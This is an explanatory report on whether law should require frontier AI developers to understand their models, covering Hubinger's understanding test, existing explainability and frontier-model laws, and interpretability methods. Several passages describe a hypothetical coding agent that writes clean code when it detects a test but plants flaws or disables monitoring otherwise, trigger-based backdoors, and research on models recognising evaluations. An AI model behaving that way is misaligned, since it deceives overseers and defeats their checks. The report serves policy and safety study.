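# Requiring explainability above a capability threshold for large AI models

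## What would an explainability requirement ask for?

An explainability requirement is a legal duty to show that people can explain an AI model, or the decisions it produces, to a stated standard. Narrow versions already apply to lenders and some other users of automated decisions. In 2023, AI safety researchers developed a more ambitious version for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers would have to show that they understood such a model well enough before releasing it, and the standard would become stricter as models became more capable.

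Makers of ordinary software could meet a duty like this fairly easily. A food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for that feature. The developer of a language model writes a training procedure, which feeds text to a network of simple calculations, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the network's billions of weights produce fluent prose and working code. Nobody wrote these weights, and a developer who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model produced one word rather than another. Developers often have to try a new model to find out what it can do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares the training process to growing a plant, because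 a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but not the exact shape.

### A decision, a mechanism, and grounds for safety

Suppose a bank uses one general-purpose model for two jobs. The model reads loan applications and refuses some of them. It also works as an agent for the bank's engineers, writing code, running it and editing files over many steps with little supervision. A law could require an explanation of a single refusal, of the model's internal workings, or of the developer's reasons for thinking the model safe. People use the word "explainable" for all three, but it is easy to have one without the others.

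An explanation of a decision tells a person why a system produced one particular output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. US rules already require a lender's notice to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (official wording, quoted in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). A lender can give a useful explanation without looking inside the model. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed telling applicants what would have changed the result, for example that someone who earned £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The lender can find that figure by rerunning the model with different incomes, so the applicant learns what to do next even though the model remains opaque.

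Even this modest kind of explanation can be unfaithful. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it describes what actually caused the output. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) separates incomplete explanations, which leave out a factor that mattered, from unsound ones, which cite a factor that did not. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a dilemma where holding course killed four men and swerving killed four women, the model chose to hold course, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, though the numbers were still equal. Overall, they found that self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do, but about 7% of the explanations from frontier models misled every model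 that tried to predict from them.

A faithful explanation can also be useless. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals that written rules had produced. In one case, a family was refused US public housing because its assets were above the limit and it owned a suitable home, either of which bars admission. The model's explanation correctly named the assets but left out the home. If the family ran down its assets on that advice, it would be refused again because of the home. In six of the seven rule systems, citing one correct reason was almost never enough when several applied, and checking whether the cited reason was true detected the problem about as well as chance. The rules were fully legible, so opacity did not cause the problem. A legislature that requires explanations has to specify whether they should be true or helpful.

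Interpretability is the attempt to understand how a model works by studying its internal computations. Josh Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, compared it to medicine in an interview with Lawfare. Chewing willow bark relieves a headache, but it is better to know which compound is responsible, because knowing the mechanism lets people guess what to expect in a new situation. Amodei describes a small success of this kind. When a model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, researchers can watch an internal representation of Dallas trigger one of Texas, which combines with "capital" to give Austin. A similar trace of the loan refusal might show that the decision depended on the applicant's postcode rather than income. Researchers would learn nothing from it about the code that the same model writes for the engineers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026)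 describes a full understanding of the mechanism behind long agent tasks as "far beyond current capabilities".

For the coding agent, the pressing question is why the developer believes it will not plant a flaw in the bank's software or switch off the monitoring. The developer would answer with evidence and argument about the model as a whole. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) call for such evidence even for models that a company uses only in-house. They group it under four headings: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. A developer could write something under each heading without tracing any of the model's internal computation.

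A developer whose model is too weak to do serious damage has good grounds for calling it safe, but may have no idea how it works and be unable to give a rejected applicant an honest reason for the decision. A bank can explain every refusal well to applicants without learning anything about its coding agent. A developer could trace thousands of mechanisms and still be unable to rule out a dangerous one among those it has not traced. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) describes the problem of credibly claiming that a mechanism is absent as "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can download.

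Political debate has mixed these meanings. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, made "explain" one of five pillars of an AI framework. Axios (2023) described this pillar as companies explaining how algorithms got to certain answers, which is the loan applicant's concern. The next month, on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the journalist Ezra Klein cited Schumer's pillar in support of a much stronger requirement, a level of interpretability that none of the major systems of the day could meet. Official texts are often no more exact. According to *Transparent AI* (2025), most regulatory documents do not specify how to evaluate explainability.

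### Standards, access and thresholds

Once drafters have settled what needs explaining, they have to choose between a performance standard, which sets the result and leaves the method open, and a design standard, which sets the method. "Find a flaw that an outside team has hidden in the model" is a performance standard for understanding. "Apply this interpretability tool before release" is a design standard, and it would become outdated once researchers had a better tool. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Schumer AI Framework and the Future of Emerging Tech Policymaking* goes further, arguing that AI policy should focus on outcomes and not on a system's inputs or design, and it faults Schumer's call for explainability on that ground. The objection has some merit, because the case for a law about understanding would be much weaker if outsiders could establish safety by watching what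 models do.

What outsiders can establish about a model depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box testing as supplying inputs and analysing outputs. White-box testing adds access to the weights and intermediate calculations, and the freedom to train the model further. Grey-box access is somewhere between the two. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results. Establishing the £45,000 figure needs only black-box access, while the postcode trace needs white-box access. Judging the developer's grounds for safety also needs outside-the-box access, since part of the reasoning concerns how the developer trained the model. Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading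 its source code. They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the outputs on those cases without fixing the flaw.

A blanket mandate would cover all behaviour of all large models, whereas a capability threshold would apply extra duties only to models above some level of measured ability, such as the ability to give real help to someone building a biological weapon. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, sets out this pattern for voluntary company policies. The company names in advance the observations that would make further scaling unsafe, tests for them, and, if it finds them, pauses scaling until its protections improve. Because ability takes a lot of work to measure, a law may use a compute threshold as a stand-in. This is an amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations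 (single arithmetic steps), and where to set it is disputed.

### Hubinger's proposal

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, made the best-known case for testing how well developers understand their models in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 with an account of its safety tests. He welcomed safety tests like OpenAI's but thought they would eventually fail at the most important task.

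Hubinger distinguished capability evaluations from alignment evaluations. A capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself to new servers, and an alignment evaluation tests under what circumstances it would try. Testers can measure a capability even if the model hides it, because they can train the model on the task itself, and training penalises poor performance. He expected this to work until models were well past human level, provided that testers had good examples to train on. The method does not work for alignment, because training the bank's agent to sabotage code would show that it can, but not whether it would have done so without that training.

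The remaining option is to watch how the model behaves. Suppose the coding agent has acquired a goal its developer did not intend, and it produces clean code whenever the input looks like a test. A tester would see exactly what they would see from a trustworthy agent. More realistic tests help only up to a point, which Hubinger illustrated with an example from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano. A model could behave well by default and misbehave only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody has publicly factored it. No tester can include those factors in a test, but the model could check them immediately if they ever appeared. This extreme example shows that testers cannot reproduce some triggers, but it does not show how likely training is to produce a model that has one.

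This was mostly theory in 2023, but *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can now often recognise an evaluation. In a talk summarised as *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research put the rate of recognition at 1–2% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models, and found that covert harmful behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

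A model that recognises a test may not act on it, however. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1%, and a later study in which stated awareness of being tested had little effect on behaviour. The precondition for Hubinger's worry is therefore met, but the size of the distortion is still unclear. Even so, an evaluator's refusal to sign suggests trouble for any legal regime that depends on signatures.

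Hubinger proposed an understanding test, which would grade how well the developer understands what sort of model it got and why training produced that one. The developer of the bank's agent would have to show why it expects good code in untested situations, and a long record of good code would not suffice. He tied the test to capability evaluations, so that developers would have to show more understanding as their models became more capable. Behavioural tests would stay, because they catch many ordinary failures and might turn up the first deceptive model for researchers to study.

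He worried that if the law entrenched behavioural audits as the test of safety, it could become nearly impossible to get laboratories to work on whether their models were deceptive. An understanding standard would instead direct a huge amount of effort into understanding models. He also expected the public to find such a standard reasonable, since other industries do not normally deploy powerful systems they do not understand.

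Later in 2023 he proposed a sequence of steps. Companies first promise to stop at set capability levels, and state openly that their commitments still lack an alignment test because nobody can write one yet. Governments then turn those promises into law. Once researchers work out how to test understanding of a model, governments make passing that test a condition of further scaling. A laboratory that reaches the dangerous level and cannot pass has to stop scaling and move its resources to interpretability.

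Hubinger acknowledges that the main obstacle is the lack of an accepted way to prove that someone understands a model. He wanted a performance standard, meaning a test that prescribed no technique but required enough understanding to catch dangerous failures and scaled with capability. He judged every technique then available insufficient. Amodei has since opposed a mandate, partly because it is unclear what a law should require.

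One reader of the 2023 plan worried that pressure for concrete standards in a field nobody understands will produce the appearance of understanding. The reader's example was neuroscience, where researchers have measured reaction times and brain activity for years and published on "attention" without knowing what attention is. Hubinger answered that his plan explicitly left the standard unspecified, and conceded that the plan fails if nobody ever specifies one. Another critic argued that governments should not wait for a test to exist, because whether one exists has no bearing on whether safety requires it.

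Hubinger still holds the core of this view. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he expects behavioural oversight to get harder as models improve, but sees no fundamental reason why inspecting their internals must get harder too. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly in a test, but it is not clear that it can better keep signs of the pretence out of its internal computations. The same essay describes current models as "pretty well aligned" and the misalignment found so far as easy to detect. On his account, an understanding test is needed mostly for models that developers have yet to build.

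A law on these lines depends on three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

- **Feasibility:** a legislature can write a threshold rule that regulators can apply and that developers cannot satisfy with paperwork.
- **Timing:** someone can choose a starting point late enough for a credible test to exist and early enough to catch the models that need it.
- **Investment:** the rule would pull laboratories' money and staff into interpretability. This is the hope behind any technology-forcing rule, one that demands a result which existing technology cannot yet deliver. Klein valued a demand for interpretability because it would slow the laboratories down, while his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin, liked such proposals partly for the research they would encourage.

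## What does the law already require AI developers to explain?

Two bodies of law would apply to the bank example from the previous section. Rules on automated decisions cover the loan refusals because of how the bank uses the model, and require the bank to give applicants a reason. Newer laws cover the model behind the bank's coding agent because of the model's size and its developer's revenue, and require documents about catastrophic risk.

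Rules on automated decisions require explanations only of individual decisions, and they usually apply to the bank or a credit-scoring company rather than the developer of the underlying model. Frontier-model laws apply to the developer, but none of them requires it to show that it understands its model.

### Explaining a decision

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase created a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

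An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy, according to the Vienna court that later heard her case. In 2019, another Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that the company had met its obligation, although the company had told CK nothing more.

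CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score, so that CK could check the answer.

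The Court of Justice took a different view, holding that CK had a right to learn "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard, because she could not be expected to follow them. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from this duty. The Court suggested that a national court might accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is essentially the kind of explanation Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

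Compliance therefore depends on whether the person can understand the decision well enough to contest it. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between its equal-weighting account and the real profile. Checking faithfulness takes roughly the material on the expert's list, which CK may never see in full. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report, a company that claims the information contains trade secrets has to give them to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests. An official, rather than the customer, may therefore have to judge whether the explanation is true. After her 2019 victory, CK waited more than five years to learn what she was entitled to.

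US credit law requires less explanation. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an applicant must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The reasons must match the factors the lender actually used, but the official commentary does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can just say "length of residence". Regulators check lenders' notices, and applicants can sue. A rejected US applicant may therefore learn which factors mattered without learning what to change, whereas one in Austria should get something closer to advice.

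The EU AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for credit assessment and hiring. Article 13 binds the provider, meaning the company that develops a system or puts its own name on it. The provider must make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limits. Most providers of stand-alone systems will assess their own compliance, and national authorities can check it afterwards. Article 13 comes closer than the other binding rules here to requiring an interpretable system, but the user only has to be able to interpret the output. If the bank builds its loan screener on somebody else's general-purpose model, it is also likely to count as the provider.

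Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person harmed by a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output has the right to ask the organisation that made the decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right also applies when the decision is not fully automated, such as when a loan officer refuses an application after reading a model's recommendation.

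Neither article is much use to applicants yet. High-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force six days earlier. The part of the Act that contains Article 13 now applies from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Credit assessment belongs to the earlier group, according to the National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the summary does not list as postponed, so its original date of August 2026 seems to stand. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were also postponed, so a bank could plausibly tell an applicant today that its loan screener is not yet a high-risk system in law.

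South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that operate "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening, to plan how they will explain a system's results and the main criteria behind them, and outline its training data. The duty applies only as far as is technically possible, a limit that the Court of Justice refused to adopt. The science ministry can investigate, order corrections and fine a company that ignores an order up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

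The qualifier makes the duty weakest for the most opaque models, because a lender with a large neural network can claim that it cannot explain its decisions, while a lender with a simple scorecard can explain everything. The Court of Justice could be stricter because a company can produce the explanation it required by rerunning the model, without examining the model's internals. Rerunning the model would not be enough to pass the understanding test that Hubinger proposed.

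The Korean Act also has a separate article for systems trained with very large amounts of computation. Their developers must assess and reduce risks and monitor safety incidents. The duty to explain is in the article on high-impact uses, and it does not apply to a system just because of the computation used to train it.

### Reporting on a frontier model

Most frontier-model laws date from after 2023 and closely resemble each other. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, codes and proposals and finds four obligations in all of them. Developers must adopt a safety framework, assess a model's dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks they find, and publish the framework, often with redactions. A company can meet all four obligations without understanding how its model works internally.

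| Law or bill | Status | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI duties | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Depends on severity, under the Code of Practice | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Optional | $1 million per violation |
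| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Optional | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Annual compliance audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill, referred to committee in July 2026 | 72 hours | Annual compliance audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | $1 million per violation, counted daily |

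According to CSIS, the EU rules cover more models than any US state law and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no "systemic risk". Providers of models that do pose systemic risk must also evaluate and stress-test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice.

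The Act's documentation annex requires providers of general-purpose models to record their main design choices and "the relevance of the different parameters", as applicable. The parameters of a language model are its weights, so a literal reading would require the developer to explain what billions of numbers are for, which nobody could do. The same phrase appears in the Act's list of documents for high-risk systems, where it makes sense for a credit scorecard that might have 20 parameters. Developers of frontier models presumably treat it as a request for a general description, which the words "as applicable" allow.

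The Code of Practice is more realistic. Its examples of evaluation methods include question sets, benchmarks, attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour, and studies of how much a model helps a human do something dangerous, but not interpretability. Elsewhere the Code mentions transparency into a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, as one emerging safety measure a company might use. A company does not break the Code simply by not using it.

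The AI Act lets the EU's AI Office, which enforces these duties, conduct its own evaluations of a model and request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. The 2026 amendments widened the office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). They did not change the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, as Tech Jack Solutions reported when negotiators reached agreement in May. An inspector could in principle demand the kind of white-box access that Casper and colleagues think a serious audit needs, but the Act does not specify how much understanding a developer must show.

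California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does not mention interpretability or any duty to explain a model. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they approach ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the decision to deploy. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. The statute defines a model weight as a number that "helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs". Interpretability researchers study this transformation, but the statute otherwise mentions weights only as something to secure against theft and tampering.

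SB 53 does cover the danger that worried Hubinger. A developer's framework must address the risk that a model used inside the company circumvents oversight. The developer must also tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a model has deceived it to subvert monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. For the bank's coding agent, this reporting duty would apply once someone had caught the agent deceiving its developer. Before then, the developer must describe how it manages the risk, but it can manage that risk entirely with behavioural tests and output monitoring.

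The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties as California's law and does not mention interpretability either. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter, and they have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

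Illinois went further by requiring outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). In the version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.

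Auditors have the narrow job of reporting whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and disclosure duties, and how good its internal controls are. The Senate text requires an explanation in one case, when the developer has departed from those duties, and that explanation concerns the company's conduct. An auditor could approve a developer that followed every step of its framework even if the framework included no attempt to understand the model. It would also be hard to argue that examining the model's internal computations was "reasonably necessary" for such an audit.

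Even this much outside checking was hard to enact. CSIS reports that lawmakers removed a third-party evaluation requirement from an early version of the RAISE Act after fierce opposition, and that California's legislature added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it. The governor vetoed an earlier and stricter California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. CSIS concludes that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. A law requiring a test of understanding, which companies cannot yet pass, would be harder to enact.

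The omission can be defended. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, argues that policymakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease that dilemma by making companies publish evidence that can inform later laws. On this view, it was sensible to start with disclosure in 2025, before anyone could say what a test of understanding should contain. But developers choose most of what they disclose. If they do not study their models' internals, their reports will give legislators little evidence about whether such a test is possible.

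These laws could make interpretability binding in one way, because all three states require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework promised to inspect a model's internal computations before each release, the company would be legally required to do so. This resembles the middle step of Hubinger's plan. But a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a cautious lawyer might advise against making the promise at all, to avoid the risk of breaking it.

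### Proposals for a national law

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closest to having a place for an understanding test. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral the same day to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science.

Like the Illinois law, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have an outside auditor check each year whether a large developer had followed its own framework. The very largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, which is harder than checking whether the company had followed them. Under the bill, they are good enough if they mitigate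 risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Verifiers would report at least every six months, cover models that a company uses only internally, and have access to the developer's systems, staff and documents.

An organisation applying for a licence would have to submit the benchmarks, technologies and metrics it planned to use, and say how it would keep them up to date as models changed. The department would revoke the licence if technical change made those methods obsolete. It would also revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified proved inadequately protected, unless the organisation had found the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

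The bill does not mention interpretability in its definitions, rulemaking powers, reporting duties or list of what a verifier must assess. A verifier could still include interpretability methods in its plan, and the department could add them to the minimum requirements for assessments, which the bill requires it to set. Verifiers might also start examining models' internals once behavioural tests became unreliable, for fear of losing their licences. Until then, a verifier could sign off based on good behaviour in tests, the kind of evidence that Hubinger expected to fail.

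A federal law could also replace some state requirements. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states let officials accept equivalent federal standards in place of their own. California and New York limit this to incident reports, while Illinois extends it to frameworks and audits. If Congress chose compliance audits, a developer in Illinois could satisfy the state by passing the federal audit, and the state would have less reason to develop a more thorough one.

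Anthropic offered legislators its Frontier Model Transparency Framework while the state bills were under discussion. CSIS places the framework among the lightest of the nine texts it compared. Anthropic has since gone beyond disclosure to argue for binding tests, in a legislative proposal of June 2026 and a draft bill that leaked in October, neither of which has legal force.

US federal policy names interpretability in one place, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which calls on government to "invest in AI interpretability, control, and robustness breakthroughs". The plan does not legally require developers to invest in any of them.

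### The duty nobody has written

Even if every law and bill described here were in force, the developer of the bank's coding agent would not have to show that it knew why the agent wrote sound code, or whether it would continue to do so outside the tests. If the agent began inserting flaws into the bank's software whenever it detected no checks on its work, the developer would already have published a framework and summarised its risk assessments. Auditors would have confirmed that the developer followed its own procedures, and a verifier might have judged those procedures adequate. Any customer whom the bank refused a loan could demand a reason. Once someone caught the agent, the developer might have to report it within days.

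Legislators have already defined frontier developers, required them to publish safety frameworks and begun to create a profession of outside auditors. European officials can already demand access to a model. These laws lack a standard for how well a developer must understand its models, with consequences for falling short. A threshold-based explainability requirement would add that standard, and it could borrow much from the existing laws.

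Whoever writes that standard will have to make a choice on which the Korean legislature and the Court of Justice differed. One option is to require only the explanations that are technically possible, which will demand the least from developers whose models are least understood. If the standard instead rejects opacity as an excuse, a developer that cannot explain its model will have to withhold it, as Hubinger intended. This second rule is defensible only if a developer could meet it by doing the necessary work.

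## How much of a frontier model's behaviour can researchers explain?

Researchers can explain selected episodes of a frontier model's behaviour, sometimes in convincing detail, but they cannot yet explain in general why such a model acts as it does. No single percentage captures their progress, because the published figures measure different things. One figure is the share of prompts that a method can trace, and another is the share of variation in a model's internal numbers that a method can reproduce. A method could score well on either measure and still miss the computation that made the bank's coding agent insert a flaw.

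Most recent progress comes from tools that examine a model's internals. For day-to-day oversight, developers have relied more on the chain of thought, which is far easier to read but has become less informative in the newest models.

### Breaking activations into features

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The model's weights stay fixed after training, but its activations change with every input, so researchers study the activations to find out what the model is doing with a particular prompt.

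Early researchers who studied individual neurons, the small computing units that each produce one number, found them hard to interpret because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

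A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. Researchers collect a large number of activations and train a second, simpler network to rebuild each one as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the use of too many features. To find out what a feature represents, a person or another model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and writes a label, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

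In 2024 this looked like a way to list all of a model's concepts. In a 2025 essay, Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, but guessed that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On that guess, the list was at most about 3% complete. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the missing features are also hard to predict. Researchers who found no feature for sabotage therefore could not rule sabotage out.

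A feature's label is only a guess until someone changes the feature and observes the effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered badly under what the researchers call "harm pressure". Adjusting a single feature linked to refusal raised its accuracy from 48.1% to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature affected the answers, though it covers one behaviour in one small model.

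Researchers use circuit tracing to estimate how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the final answer for a single prompt. They map these influences in a diagram called an attribution graph, like the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin that Amodei described. They can test the graph by suppressing one of its features and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. When Anthropic published its main results with this method in early 2025, its researchers said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Each graph explains only one prompt, so a developer would need a great many to cover a coding agent's work over a long task.

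Probes are a simpler method. Researchers label a set of examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, record the model's activations on each, and train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then test it on new examples. Probes often work well, and they take little enough computation to run on everything a model does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that, in open-weight models, trained classifiers usually detect harmful text better than individual neurons do. But a probe can detect only what researchers thought to look for and could find labelled examples of. It also shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use when it produces its answer.

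### Turning activations into words

In 2026, Anthropic published two methods that produce text an auditor can read directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the first, the Jacobian lens. For an activation at any layer, the lens gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

To build the lens, researchers measure how a tiny change to the activation at one layer would alter the activations at the final layer, where the model converts them into a prediction of the next token. They average this effect over all token positions in a thousand sample prompts:

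J_ℓ = average of ( ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t )

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ for token t, and t′ is the same token or any later one. The result is one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by its layer's matrix and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves the concepts the model is generally ready to put into words.

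In one demonstration, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The output contained only the sentence. The lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones.

The researchers also tested whether these words affected the model. They asked it to think of a sport and, before it answered, swapped the internal vector for "soccer" with the one for "rugby". The model then named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers 88% of the time. They then split each concept's full representation into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. Swapping the first part worked in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder worked in only 5%, even though it made up about 93% of the representation by variance, a measure of how much the numbers differ from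 case to case.

The part of the activations that the lens can express, which the paper calls the J-space, accounts for at most 10% of their total variance. In the first third of the model's layers, the lens produces mostly noise. The basic version also handles only concepts that fit into a single token. Anthropic's October *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe an improved lens that discards the noisiest data and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning.

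The small share of variance matters less than it seems to, because the J-space appears to carry much of the model's deliberate reasoning. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still spoke fluently and interacted normally but lost its higher-order abilities. A more serious problem for an auditor is that a model can act on information that does not appear in the lens. When asked to continue a passage set in the past, the model correctly used the past tense, but the word "past" appeared in the lens only when the researchers asked directly when the events took place. A habit of writing insecure code could be just as automatic and might not show up in the lens.

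Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in whole sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build each one from two modified copies of the model they are studying. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, and teaches the second to reconstruct better. This objective doesn't require readable English, so the researchers start both copies on ordinary text summaries and penalise the first for drifting too far from that starting point.

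Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score each autoencoder by the fraction of variance explained. Guessing the average activation every time would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, reading one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. This doesn't mean they can explain 60–80% of what a model does, because the missing 20–40% could contain something important. The swap experiments with the Jacobian lens showed that about 7% of a concept's representation can largely determine the answer.

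The descriptions also contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a particular chronicle that did not appear in the text. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across neighbouring tokens, so the researchers rely mainly on those kinds of claims.

Researchers have several ways to check whether a description reflects the model's computation. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they edited the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt the activation from the edited text, and pushed the model in that direction. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. They also translated descriptions into French, which barely affected the reconstruction, so the descriptions probably did not rely on a private code between the two copies of the model.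 These checks are encouraging, but there is still no way to verify a description of what a model believed. The researchers could measure the rate of false claims only for statements about the input text, which they could check directly.

### What the tools found before release

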